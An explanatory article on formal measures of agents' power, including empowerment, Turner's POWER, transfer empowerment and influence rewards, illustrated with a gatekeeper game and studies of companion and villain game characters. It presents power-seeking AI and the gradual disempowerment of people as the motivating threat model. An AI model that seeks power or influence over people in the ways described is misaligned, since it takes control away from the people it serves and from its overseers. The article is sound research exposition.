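# Formal measures of one agent's power over another

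## Power to act and power over someone else

Formal measures of power assign a number to how powerful an agent is. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. Political scientists and game theorists wrote several such measures in the 1950s to compare voters, senators and presidents. AI researchers took up the subject in the 2000s, when they were looking for a goal general enough to suit any animal or robot. They now have a more pressing reason to measure power, because a capable AI system may gather power almost whatever its goal is, and people may give up control to such systems in many small steps that each go unnoticed. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) conclude in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that catching a system that is amassing power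 and tracking how much power people still have both require a way to measure it.

Most of the measures from AI research capture how much one agent can do. How much it can do to someone else is a different quantity. Take a father and his grown-up daughter, who both drive, and one car whose keys he keeps in his pocket. He can drive to the coast whenever he likes. That is power to: the ability to bring about an outcome, whoever else it affects. He can also settle whether she drives to the coast, and that is power over: the ability to change what another agent does, gets or is able to do. Now buy her a car of her own. He can still reach the coast exactly as before, but he no longer has a say in her trips. A number that tracked only what he can do would not have moved. (When power over someone is lasting and nobody can effectively check it, the word is dominance, and political philosophers have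 built whole theories around it.)

### Dahl's measure

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from two people giving orders to traffic. One stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, and nobody would credit him with power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. The other is a policeman at an intersection where most cars go straight ahead. He orders them to turn, and they turn. The difference lies in what the drivers would have done without the order, and Dahl made that difference his formula. Let A be the agent whose power is in question, w something A might do, B another person and x something B might do in response. Then

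$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that B does x if A does w, and $p_2$ is the probability that B does x if A does not do w.

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, so M is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does x after w and never otherwise. M can also be negative. If a boy would have stayed at home but reliably goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn, the person asking has negative power over him. The formula does not include A's intentions.

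M measures one agent's power over one other agent, for one action and one response, and Dahl saw no valid way to add such numbers up. He could get ten students into an examination room on a Friday afternoon with near certainty, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought nobody could say which of them had more power without first deciding which people and which behaviours count as comparable, and that this decision depends on the purpose of the research. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to give an AI system a single score for its power over people.

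The data can also mislead. With two colleagues, Dahl had ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their recorded votes. A senator who simply guessed what the majority would do and voted with it would top such a ranking, even though the Senate has power over him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. The problem lies in the data rather than the formula, because a list of votes does not show what the Senate would have done without that senator. Any estimate of power based on records of behaviour runs the same risk.

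*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) compares five definitions of power and shows how widely they can disagree. If three people have equal chances to influence a group decision and no chance to influence each other, a voting index gives each of them a power of 1/3, while Dahl's measure gives 0 for every pair. Riker called definitions like the voting index ego-oriented, because they concern getting one's way on the outcome, and definitions like Dahl's other-oriented. The total ego-oriented power in a group is fixed, so if one member loses control of the outcome, someone else must have gained it. Power over others need not have a fixed total, because it can be zero for everyone at once, which seems right.

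### Several agents in one model

AI researchers usually define their measures within a Markov game. The model has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step all the agents act, and the current state and their joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent has a reward function, which gives it a number based on the state and the joint action. An agent's return is the total reward it collects. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) explains that every agent's return depends on what all the others do. An agent's policy is a rule for what it does in each situation, possibly with some randomness.

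A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process (MDP). A modeller can turn any Markov game into an MDP by fixing the other agents' policies and treating their behaviour as part of the environment. This is legitimate and makes the mathematics much easier. It also causes most of the problems with single-agent measures, because the model no longer represents the other agents' options or rewards, so the measures don't capture any loss of either.

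### Empowerment

Empowerment rests on mutual information, which is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another. For two variables X and Y it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Someone sets a light switch up or down by tossing a fair coin. If the lamp always follows the switch, you can work out the switch's position by looking at the lamp, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit. It drops to about 0.53 bits if the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, and to 0 if the switch has no wires behind it.

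Suppose now that the person never touches a working switch and leaves it up all year. The mutual information between switch and lamp is 0, since neither varies, yet the person could still turn off the light. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), dealt with this by taking a maximum. They defined an agent's empowerment as the largest mutual information it could create between its next n actions and what its sensors register afterwards:

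$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

A is the sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading at the end of it, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a communication channel, in this case the channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations. The idle switch-owner has 1 bit of empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani likewise stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) that the measure concerns how the agent could affect the world, whether or not it ever does.

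When each action has only one possible outcome, an agent that can bring about any of N distinguishable results has log₂ N bits of empowerment, and one whose actions make no difference has zero (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). But an agent may not know what it can do. A prisoner who wrongly believes his cell door is locked has options he will never use. For such cases, *Active Inference* (2026) computes empowerment twice, once with the true effects of actions (objective empowerment) and once with the effects the agent believes they have (subjective empowerment).

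### POWER

Empowerment has no goals in it. The main alternative is built on them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they write their measure in capitals. The recipe is to draw a reward function R at random from some distribution of possible goals, work out the most reward the agent could collect from its current state s if that were its goal, and average over many draws:

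$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big( V^*_R(s) - R(s) \big)$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve from state s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor that multiplies reward for each step of delay. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the current state, which the agent did nothing to bring about. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

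Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, its average reward. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With n such states, its POWER is n/(n+1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

POWER depends heavily on the chosen distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues note that if every goal in the distribution rewards staying in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Their main theorems avoid dependence on any single distribution by comparing each one with its permutations, the versions in which states swap rewards, and showing that states with more options have more POWER in most of them. They also concede that the definition assumes a perfect planner. Some choice of lottery ticket wins the jackpot, but it would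 be odd to say that a ticket-buyer has the power to win, so they offer a variant that uses only the policies the agent knows how to find. They criticize empowerment because the number of steps n is arbitrary. In one of their small environments, its value keeps changing with whether n is odd or even and never settles.

### Neither number shows who loses

Neither formula has a separate term for other people. Each contains one agent's actions, plus that agent's observations or possible rewards. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately, writing that what other agents perceive does not matter. A woman who shares a workshop might double the number of machines she can use by learning how they work, or by changing the lock so that her neighbour can no longer reach them. Her empowerment rises by the same 1 bit either way.

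Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers anyone else. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), fills this gap with the informal premise that there are only so many resources to go around, so AI systems with the wrong objectives will take them from people. This is plausible for land or electricity but much less so for an agent that gains by learning something, and in any case the premise is not part of the mathematics.

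An agent's own empowerment does not measure its power over another agent, and attempts to build harmful or social behaviour from empowerment have run into this limit. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) aimed to create a video-game villain that could hinder the player in any game. The villain's objective includes the player's empowerment as a separate term, weighted −0.5, alongside the villain's own, weighted +0.5. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to many agents and treats the others' actions as noise in each agent's calculation. A neighbour's interference can therefore lower an agent's empowerment, but that value alone does not identify the neighbour or measure the neighbour's power.

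### The gatekeeper example

We can compare measures on equal terms in a small game with two agents, G, who controls a gate, and W, who wants to get into one of four rooms. The room W wants is drawn uniformly at random before the game starts. G moves first and has three choices. Open leaves all four rooms reachable, Half leaves rooms 1 and 2, and Shut leaves only room 1. W sees G's choice and must then enter a reachable room. W enters the room it wants if it can, and otherwise picks a reachable room at random. This can be written as a Markov game in which W can only wait at the first step and G can only wait at the second.

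W's empowerment after each move is the logarithm of the number of rooms it can reach: log₂ 4 = 2 bits, log₂ 2 = 1 bit and log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The last two columns follow from W's policy. After Half, for instance, W gets the room it wants only when that is room 1 or room 2, which is half the time.

| G's move | Rooms W can reach | W's empowerment | Chance W gets the room it wants | Chance W enters room 1 |
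|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits | 1 | 1/4 |
| Half | 1, 2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shut | 1 | 0 bits | 1/4 | 1 |

If G's sensors register only the position of the gate, G can produce three distinguishable results, so its empowerment before it moves is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It would still be 1.58 bits if W went home and the building were empty and locked. The figure therefore leaves out G's power over W, which is what makes G a gatekeeper rather than someone playing with a lever.

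### What a measure of power over has to settle

Anyone who wants a number for G's power over W has to make four decisions, and the measures proposed so far make them differently.

One choice is whose loss counts. This is trivial with a single W, but with two people behind the gate, someone must decide whether taking 1 bit from each is as bad as taking 2 bits from one of them. A plain sum treats the two as equal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes the choice explicit by building its objective in layers: first a person's ability to attain each possible goal, then that person's overall power, then everyone's combined power, then the total over time. Each layer needs its own rule for combining the numbers, and each rule contains a judgement about fairness.

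The measured effect of a move also depends on what G would otherwise have chosen. Half leaves W with 1 bit less if the alternative was Open, but 1 bit more if it was Shut. Dahl's measure has the same dependence. If Shut is the action and "W enters room 1" is the response, M is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 against Open and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 against Half. Dahl describes the alternative as A not doing w, which is clear enough when A either threatens Jones or keeps quiet. With three moves, this description no longer picks out one case, so the modeller has to name a reference policy, meaning the behaviour to compare with what the agent actually does.

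Suppose a gatekeeper G chooses Open every day for thirty years and never takes anything from W. A measure of power exercised gives G zero power over W, but a measure of power held does not, because W needed G's permission to enter every room. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, firmly favours power held. In that model an AI adviser influences a person through messages, and the person's power is what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser chooses to say, so the adviser's good behaviour does not increase it. By that standard W has one guaranteed room, and so 0 bits of power, even before G acts. The standard is strict, and it fits the everyday sense that a person who depends on someone's goodwill is not in control, but it does not distinguish a benevolent gatekeeper from a spiteful one.

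The remaining decision is which goals to measure power over. When G chooses Shut, W loses nothing if it only ever wants room 1 and everything if it wants room 4. Empowerment ignores goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how this can lead to a bad choice. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides what will respond to the person's actions. If the robot connects a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any goal, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. If the robot connects the goals instead, the person can reach any one of the four at any of three moments, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would connect the useless switches.

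POWER does include goals, but it averages over a distribution of them that somebody has to choose. Oberman rejects any such distribution for a human being, because the person has one set of preferences, and points out that situations can sometimes be ordered without a distribution. If everything a person can bring about in one situation is also possible in another, the second gives at least as much power whatever the person wants. In the gatekeeper example, the rooms left by Shut are among those left by Half, which are among those left by Open, so no reasonable measure of what W can do will rank a more closed gate above a more open one. If G instead chooses between leaving rooms 1 and 2 and leaving only room 3, neither set contains the other, and measures can disagree. Empowerment is 1 bit for the pair and 0 for the single room, but a W who wants room 3 would prefer the single room.

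## Empowerment measured between agents

G's own empowerment is 1.58 bits whether or not W is in the building, because the calculation ends at G's own sensors. The obvious repair is to keep G's actions at one end of the channel and put W's sensors at the other. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, call the result transfer empowerment:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{G \to W} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_G; S_W)$$

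Here $A_G$ is what G does and $S_W$ is what W observes afterwards. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary empowerment.

### The gatekeeper's influence in bits

G's transfer empowerment over W depends on what counts as W's observation. If the observation includes the gate's position, which W can see, G has log₂ 3 bits. But G would have just as much over a passer-by who glanced at the gate and walked on, so a more sensible choice is the room W ends up in. G's transfer empowerment is then lower, because W could end up in room 1 after any of G's three moves.

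Suppose G plays Open with probability 1/3, Half with probability 1/6 and Shut with probability 1/2. Averaged over these moves, W ends up in room 1 with probability 2/3, in room 2 with probability 1/6, and in rooms 3 and 4 with probability 1/12 each. The entropy of that distribution, the standard measure of uncertainty, is 1.418 bits. Given G's move, the remaining entropy is 2 bits after Open, 1 bit after Half and 0 bits after Shut, or 0.833 bits on average. The difference is the mutual information, which is log₂(3/2), or about 0.585 bits.

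No other mix does better. One can check this by comparing the distribution of rooms after each move with the overall average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. After Shut, W is certain to be in room 1, which has an average probability of 2/3, so the divergence is log₂(1 ÷ 2/3) = log₂(3/2). For Half it is ½ log₂(3/4) + ½ log₂ 3 = log₂(3/2), and Open gives the same value. If one move had a larger divergence than the others, G could raise the mutual information by playing it more often, but all three are equal.

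As with ordinary empowerment, G need not choose actions with these probabilities. A gatekeeper who has chosen Open every day for thirty years still has 0.585 bits of transfer empowerment, so the measure captures the power G holds, whether or not G uses it. Mutual information under the policy this gatekeeper actually follows would be zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a quantity of that kind, effective empowerment, to measure what a bystander loses when an assistant helps someone else.

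The figure also doesn't show how much G's transfer empowerment varies with what W wants. It is 0 if W only ever wants room 1, because W goes there whatever G does. It is 1 bit if W wants room 2, since Shut sends W to room 1 and the other moves let it into room 2. It is log₂(9/4), about 1.17 bits, if W wants room 3 or room 4. The overall figure of 0.585 bits is lower than most of these because anyone who sees only W's room cannot tell whether W is in room 1 by choice.

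### The obeyed announcer

Without the gate, all four rooms are open. G calls out a room number, and W always goes to that room. G can produce four distinguishable results, so its transfer empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, more than three times what it had with the gate. Although W always follows G's call, it can still walk into any of the four rooms, so its own empowerment is 2 bits, the same as after Open.

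W might obey G because G can see which rooms are on fire, because W trusts G's taste, because W is in the habit of obeying, or because G will attack W otherwise. The last is a clear case of dominance, but the score is 2 bits in all four cases. A high transfer empowerment shows that W's behaviour depends on G, but not whether W could change that.

Salge and Polani describe the two routes that produce this ambiguity. One agent's action can change the environment, and the other agent perceives the change. Alternatively, the other agent can notice the action and react, and its reaction alters what it then observes. The gate works mainly by the first route, since it removes rooms, and the announcement works entirely through W's reaction, but transfer empowerment does not distinguish between the two routes.

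One way to separate the two cases is by what W loses if it stops responding to G. W can ignore the announcer and go where it likes, which brings G's transfer empowerment to zero without W losing anything. With the gate in place, W can also bring it to zero by always going to room 1 without looking at the gate, but W then gets the room it wants only a quarter of the time. This makes it awkward to treat transfer empowerment as a measure of power over W, because a gatekeeper would look powerless if the person they shut out had stopped trying after being shut out for so long.

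Salge and Polani argue that control over a shared variable is a limited resource, so that if one agent has full control of it, the other has none. In one of their simulations, a safety mechanism stops a robot whenever a person comes close. The person's transfer empowerment over the robot rises in exactly the area around the person where the robot's own empowerment starts to fall. The announcer is a counterexample to the general claim. G has 2 bits of influence over which room W is in, and W has 2 bits of control over it too. Neither figure reduces the other, because each calculation lets one agent act freely and holds the other's policy fixed. The argument does hold when agents influence each other only through the environment, and it is why Salge and Polani want robots to increase people's transfer empowerment over them, rather than their own over people. A robot that sought influence over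 people would have an incentive to take control away from them.

Mutual information also ignores which result goes with which action. If W went to room 2 whenever G called out room 1, to room 3 whenever G called out room 2, and so on, G would still have 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly prove that rewiring an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome doesn't change the mutual information between goals and outcomes, even though the person using it now never gets what they want. G can correct for the shift if G knows about it, but otherwise G influences W without being able to send W to a chosen room.

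### Companions and villains

Transfer empowerment has had most of its use in video games, as one part of an objective for computer-controlled characters. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a companion that helps the player. The villain that Guckelsberger and colleagues built two years later runs on nearly the same rule, which they call coupled empowerment minimisation. Before each move, the program picks the action that maximises

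$$\alpha_A\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^{A}_{t+2}\big] + \alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^{P}_{t+1}\big] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^{T}_{t+2}\big]$$

$\mathfrak{E}^{A}$ is the villain's own empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}^{P}$ is the player's. Their default weights are 0.5 and −0.5, so the villain tries to keep its own options open and reduce the player's. $\mathfrak{E}^{T}$, with a weight of 0.1, is transfer empowerment from the villain's actions to the player's sensors. This term is meant to keep the villain where it can affect what the player perceives, so that if it cannot reduce the player's options now, it may get a chance later.

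The characters take turns, so the program evaluates the player's empowerment at time t+1, when the player moves next, and the other two terms at t+2, when the villain moves again. Each term looks three actions ahead. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over possible futures, which is necessary because the player's actions are not known in advance. The program treats all the player's available actions as equally likely.

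A villain of this kind in charge of the gate would choose Shut. After Open, Half and Shut, W has 2, 1 and 0 bits of empowerment, so the player term contributes −1, −0.5 and 0. G makes no further moves that day, so the other two terms are the same for all three choices and don't affect the decision. The companion has weights of 0.5 on the player's empowerment, 0.2 on its own and 0.3 on transfer. Its player term contributes 1, 0.5 and 0, so it would choose Open.

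The weight on transfer empowerment is positive for both the companion and the enemy, since each has to be close enough to the player to act. Salge and Polani report that without this term, the companion would not follow the player through narrow corridors, where its own empowerment was low. Because both agents seek influence over the player, high transfer empowerment alone is not a sign of domination. The two agents differ in the sign of the weight on the player's own empowerment.

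Guckelsberger and colleagues tested the villain in a simple dungeon game. With the default weights and a ranged weapon, it stayed in its own half of the room and shot the player only when they entered it. They call this type the opportunist. When they set the weight on the player's empowerment to −1.0 and the weight on the villain's own empowerment to almost zero, it chased the player around the room. On a platform surrounded by lava, a villain that could only move walked up to the player and stood in the way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back.

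The researchers then gave the villain the ability to heal. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them when they were about to die, leaving them with too little health to make it back to the platform. A living player whom the villain can affect adds to the villain's own empowerment, while a player stranded in lava has hardly any empowerment. When the researchers reduced the weight on the villain's own empowerment, the villain let the player die. Keeping the player alive but stranded comes closest of any behaviour in the study to dominance in the ordinary sense, and it arose without any term for dominance in the objective.

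In the last experiment, the player walked down a corridor past three turrets whose triggers were on the villain's side of a wall. The villain stepped on the right triggers to hit the player, and waited between triggers when the player was between turrets. Transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers that could hit the player at their current position. In this level, the villain could affect the player most from the far side of a wall, so transfer empowerment is not just a preference for standing near people.

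The results depended heavily on two modelling choices. A wounded character can usually still do everything a healthy one can, so with a short lookahead an injury would not lower its empowerment. The researchers therefore made a wounded character's actions fail more often, in proportion to the health it had lost, so that injury did lower empowerment. The program also treats the player's moves as random regardless of what the player sees, so it leaves out influence that works through the player's reactions. In the announcer example, the same assumption would mean that W entered a random room regardless of what G called out, and G's transfer empowerment over W's room would be 0 bits instead of 2.

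Guckelsberger and colleagues chose a qualitative study because they thought quantitative measures would not capture how surprising and believable the behaviour was. They controlled the player themselves and picked the combinations of levels and abilities that produced the biggest differences. The study is good evidence that the objective can produce recognisably hostile behaviour in several settings without changes to its formula. It does not show how often the villain succeeds, how it would fare against players who don't know what the researchers hope to see, or how much the transfer term contributes at a weight of 0.1. They left a quantitative comparison, with game-playing programs in place of the experimenters, for later work. *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (Guckelsberger, 2020) describes both the companion and the villain studies as qualitative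 and observational.

### Other agents as noise

Shah and colleagues instead ask how much control an agent has over its own future when others are acting at the same time. Their model borrows the interference channel from telecommunications, in which several transmitters each have their own receiver and disturb one another's signals. Here, an agent's actions are its signal, its own later sensor reading is the receiver, and other agents' actions are interference.

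To make the calculation feasible, Shah and colleagues assume that actions are small and random nudges to a system that would otherwise run by itself. They work out how much each agent's nudges would shift its own state and everybody else's. If each of two agents controls a single quantity, agent 1's empowerment in bits comes to

$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_{11}P_1}{\sigma^2 + g_{12}P_2}\right)$$

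$P_1$ and $P_2$ are the agents' budgets, which limit how hard they can push. $g_{11}$ and $g_{12}$ are how strongly agent 1's and agent 2's pushes affect agent 1's reading, and σ² is sensor noise. Suppose the signal $g_{11}P_1$ is 15 and the noise σ² is 1. With no neighbour, agent 1's empowerment is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. If a neighbour adds interference of 4, the total noise rises to 5 and agent 1's empowerment falls to ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit.

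The neighbour therefore reduces agent 1's empowerment by a whole bit. Its transfer empowerment over agent 1 is much smaller, because if agent 1 keeps pushing at full budget, its own actions drown out the neighbour's, and the neighbour can convey only ½ log₂(1 + 4/16), or about 0.16 bits. Similarly, someone who shakes the table while you are writing can ruin your handwriting without being able to make it spell a word. How much one agent can affect what another observes is a separate quantity from how much control it can take away, and a measure of power over others arguably needs the second more.

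Agents can usually push in several directions, and a procedure called water-filling finds the best way to divide their budget among them. It works like pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. The height of the floor is the noise in each direction relative to how strongly the agent's pushes register there. The water collects in the deepest parts, and its depth at each point is the effort to put into that direction. With floors at 1 and 3 and a budget of 4, the water settles at a level of 4, so the agent puts 3 units into the less noisy direction and 1 into the other.

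When several agents act at once, each agent's actions add noise to the others' channels. Shah and colleagues handle this with iterative water-filling, in which the agents take turns dividing their effort to maximize their own empowerment, given what the others are currently doing. The process stops when no agent changes its division. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent could increase its own empowerment by changing its division of effort alone. Under certain conditions, the process reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

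The equilibrium describes hypothetical pushes and serves only to assign each state a value. When an agent chooses a real action, it aims for the state with the highest value, assuming that all the others do nothing at that moment. Even a neighbour who has never interfered with anyone lowers the agent's empowerment, because the calculation assumes the neighbour pushes at random with its full budget. This is a reasonable way to measure the power an agent holds, but it treats a steady, predictable neighbour as no less disruptive than an erratic one of the same strength.

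The simplest test links two pendulums at the tips with an elastic tendon. Each agent can apply torque only at its own hinge and observes only its own angle, and each tries to maximise its own empowerment, which tends to be high when its pendulum is balanced upright. If one agent is much stronger, it usually gets its pendulum upright and holds it there, and the tendon keeps the weaker agent's pendulum down. If they are about equally strong, both pendulums can end up upright together. Each agent then has high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent has when it keeps the other's pendulum down. With a maximum torque below roughly 0.5, neither agent gets its pendulum upright.

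In the altruistic variant, the right-hand agent maximises the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum then reaches the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not do so alone. This range widens as the right-hand agent gets stronger, whereas greater strength on the right keeps the left pendulum down when the right-hand agent maximises its own empowerment.

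Shah and colleagues call the lopsided outcome dominance. They identify it by which pendulum is upright across a grid of torque limits, and do not compute one agent's power over the other. Their model already contains what this calculation needs, namely the effect of each agent's actions on every other agent's state. They note that empowerment could in principle measure influence over others, but leave this for future work.

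Another simulation modelled a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to copy their neighbours' direction. With only these rules, the agents soon all head the same way, and their average empowerment falls as each loses control over its own heading. When every agent maximises its own empowerment, the flock instead splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. The copying agents lose control by conforming, without any agent dominating another, so a search for a single powerful agent would miss the loss.

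### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put influence over others directly into the objective. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, and paid them extra for affecting what other agents did. Agent k's bonus at each step is

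$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\Big\|\,p(a^j \mid s^j)\Big]$$

The program takes the probabilities of agent j's next action given what agent k actually did. It then computes what those probabilities would have been under each action k could have taken, and averages them. Agent k's bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and averaged probabilities, summed over all the other agents. Averaged over time, the bonus equals the mutual information between k's actions and the others' actions.

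For the gatekeeper, W's action is the room it enters. If G plays its three moves equally often, the bonus is 0.78 bits for Shut, 0.49 for Open and 0.39 for Half, with an average of 0.55. A G that always plays Open gets no bonus, because W's behaviour never departs from its average. Since the bonus rewards only the influence G actually exerts, a G trained on it alone would have an incentive to move towards the mix that maximises mutual information, in which it shuts the gate half the time. Transfer empowerment, used as a measurement, creates no such incentive, because it stays at 0.585 bits however G behaves.

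Jaques and colleagues also gave the agents ordinary rewards in their experiments, and the results were benign. They used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate, although each has an incentive not to. Groups that included agents with the influence bonus collected more apples in both games. In one run of Cleanup, the single agent with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, so another agent that could not see the apple could infer from the movement that there was one.

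Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways. They think the risk goes away if the influence has to pass through messages, because a listener trained only on its own reward is free to ignore anything that doesn't help it. Consistent with this, agents influenced more by messages tended to get more reward across 100 training conditions, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The influence was also occasional, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps. They add that the same agents meet repeatedly in their games, so others would stop listening to a liar, and that this may not hold for one-off encounters.

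The argument is weaker than it looks, even with repeated encounters, because a credible threat also passes the test. Someone who hears "leave or I'll hurt you" does better by listening than by ignoring it, so a speaker who can carry out threats could gain influence this way while leaving the listener worse off than if the two had never met. The correlation can't rule this out because it compares listeners with one another, not with how they would have fared had they never met the speaker.

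van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, object to the influence bonus on different grounds. Mutual information can be high only if both agents vary their behaviour, and late in training the best strategy may leave little room for variation. They reward transfer empowerment instead, measured from one agent's action to the other agent's next action, so that the agents need only be ready to react to each other. Their test is close to a trained version of the obeyed announcer. A speaker knows which landmark is the target and sends one symbol at a time, and a listener has to move there. Both receive the same reward.

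The simple task has three landmarks and three symbols. The challenging task has six landmarks but only five symbols, so the speaker does better to give directions than to name places. The hard task adds six obstacles, and the listener cannot see the landmarks. The table gives the listener's average distance from the target after training, where lower is better.

| Extra reward | Simple | Challenging | Hard | Collision rate, hard task |
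|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment helped only in the hard task and was a hindrance in the simple one. The comparison with social influence is not entirely fair, because van der Heiden and colleagues trained the social influence version with a decentralised method and the other two with a centralised one. When they fed fixed symbols to the successful listeners, they found that the speaker had nearly perfect control over the listener's movements and could even make it stop. The listener had lost no options and benefited from obeying, so the score was very high even though the speaker did not dominate the listener.

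More recent work has moved from measuring how much one agent changes another's behaviour to measuring whether the change is useful. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent credit when its actions make its teammates more certain about what to do, and when they align the agents' preferences. In the paper's example, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, and a teammate who needs to get through becomes more likely to head that way. If the key had opened locks that led nowhere useful, the teammate would have had more options but been no better off.

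That is a fair criticism of counting options, but W's certainty alone doesn't distinguish a gatekeeper who opens every room from one who shuts all but one. After Open, W can enter the room it wants, and after Shut, only room 1 is left, so in both cases W knows exactly where to go and the entropy of its choice is 0 bits. The entropy rises to an average of 0.5 bits after Half, because a W that wants room 3 or room 4 has to pick at random between the two rooms it can reach.

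## Option-value power with several players

Measuring influence in bits leaves out whether W gets what it wants. POWER takes wants into account by finding the most reward an agent could collect under each possible goal, then averaging over a distribution of goals. That maximum is well defined for a single agent, but with two agents it depends on what the other one does. W can guarantee success if G opens the gate but has at most a one-in-four chance if G shuts it, so W's POWER is undefined until G's behavior is specified.

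If we assume that everybody plays as well as possible and compute the rewards at a Nash equilibrium, a player's POWER can have more than one value, because many games have several equilibria. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose both get 2 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. It is an equilibrium for the first driver to keep going and the second to swerve, and so is the reverse. The first driver gets 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other. Nothing in the rules favours either equilibrium, so the driver's POWER could be either number.

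Another option is to measure what a player can achieve when all the other players do their best to stop them. Turner at first thought that power might mean this, and later decided that it wasn't quite right. The measure is close to Oberman's standard of what a person can guarantee, and it gives a single number. But almost nobody could achieve anything against that much opposition, so nearly everyone would score close to zero.

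### Holding the other players' strategies fixed

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, take the other players' strategies as given. Their model is a Bayesian game, in which each player starts with a private type that determines what it wants. Everyone knows the distribution the types come from, but each player sees only its own. The players then act at the same time, and player i gets a reward $r_i(t_i, a)$ that depends on its type $t_i$ and on the full list of actions a. A strategy $\sigma_i$ gives the probability of each action for each type. If player i has type $t_i$ and takes action $a_i$, its expected reward is

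$$f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i, a)\big]$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the usual shorthand for the strategies of everyone except i, and the average runs over the others' types and any randomness in their choices. Player i's POWER is then

$$\text{POWER}(i, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

Player i's option-value power is how well the player's best action serves a randomly drawn goal, given how the others play, averaged over goals. Player i's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula because the formula takes the maximum over the player's actions. The discount factor and current state from the single-agent formula don't appear either, because the game lasts a single round.

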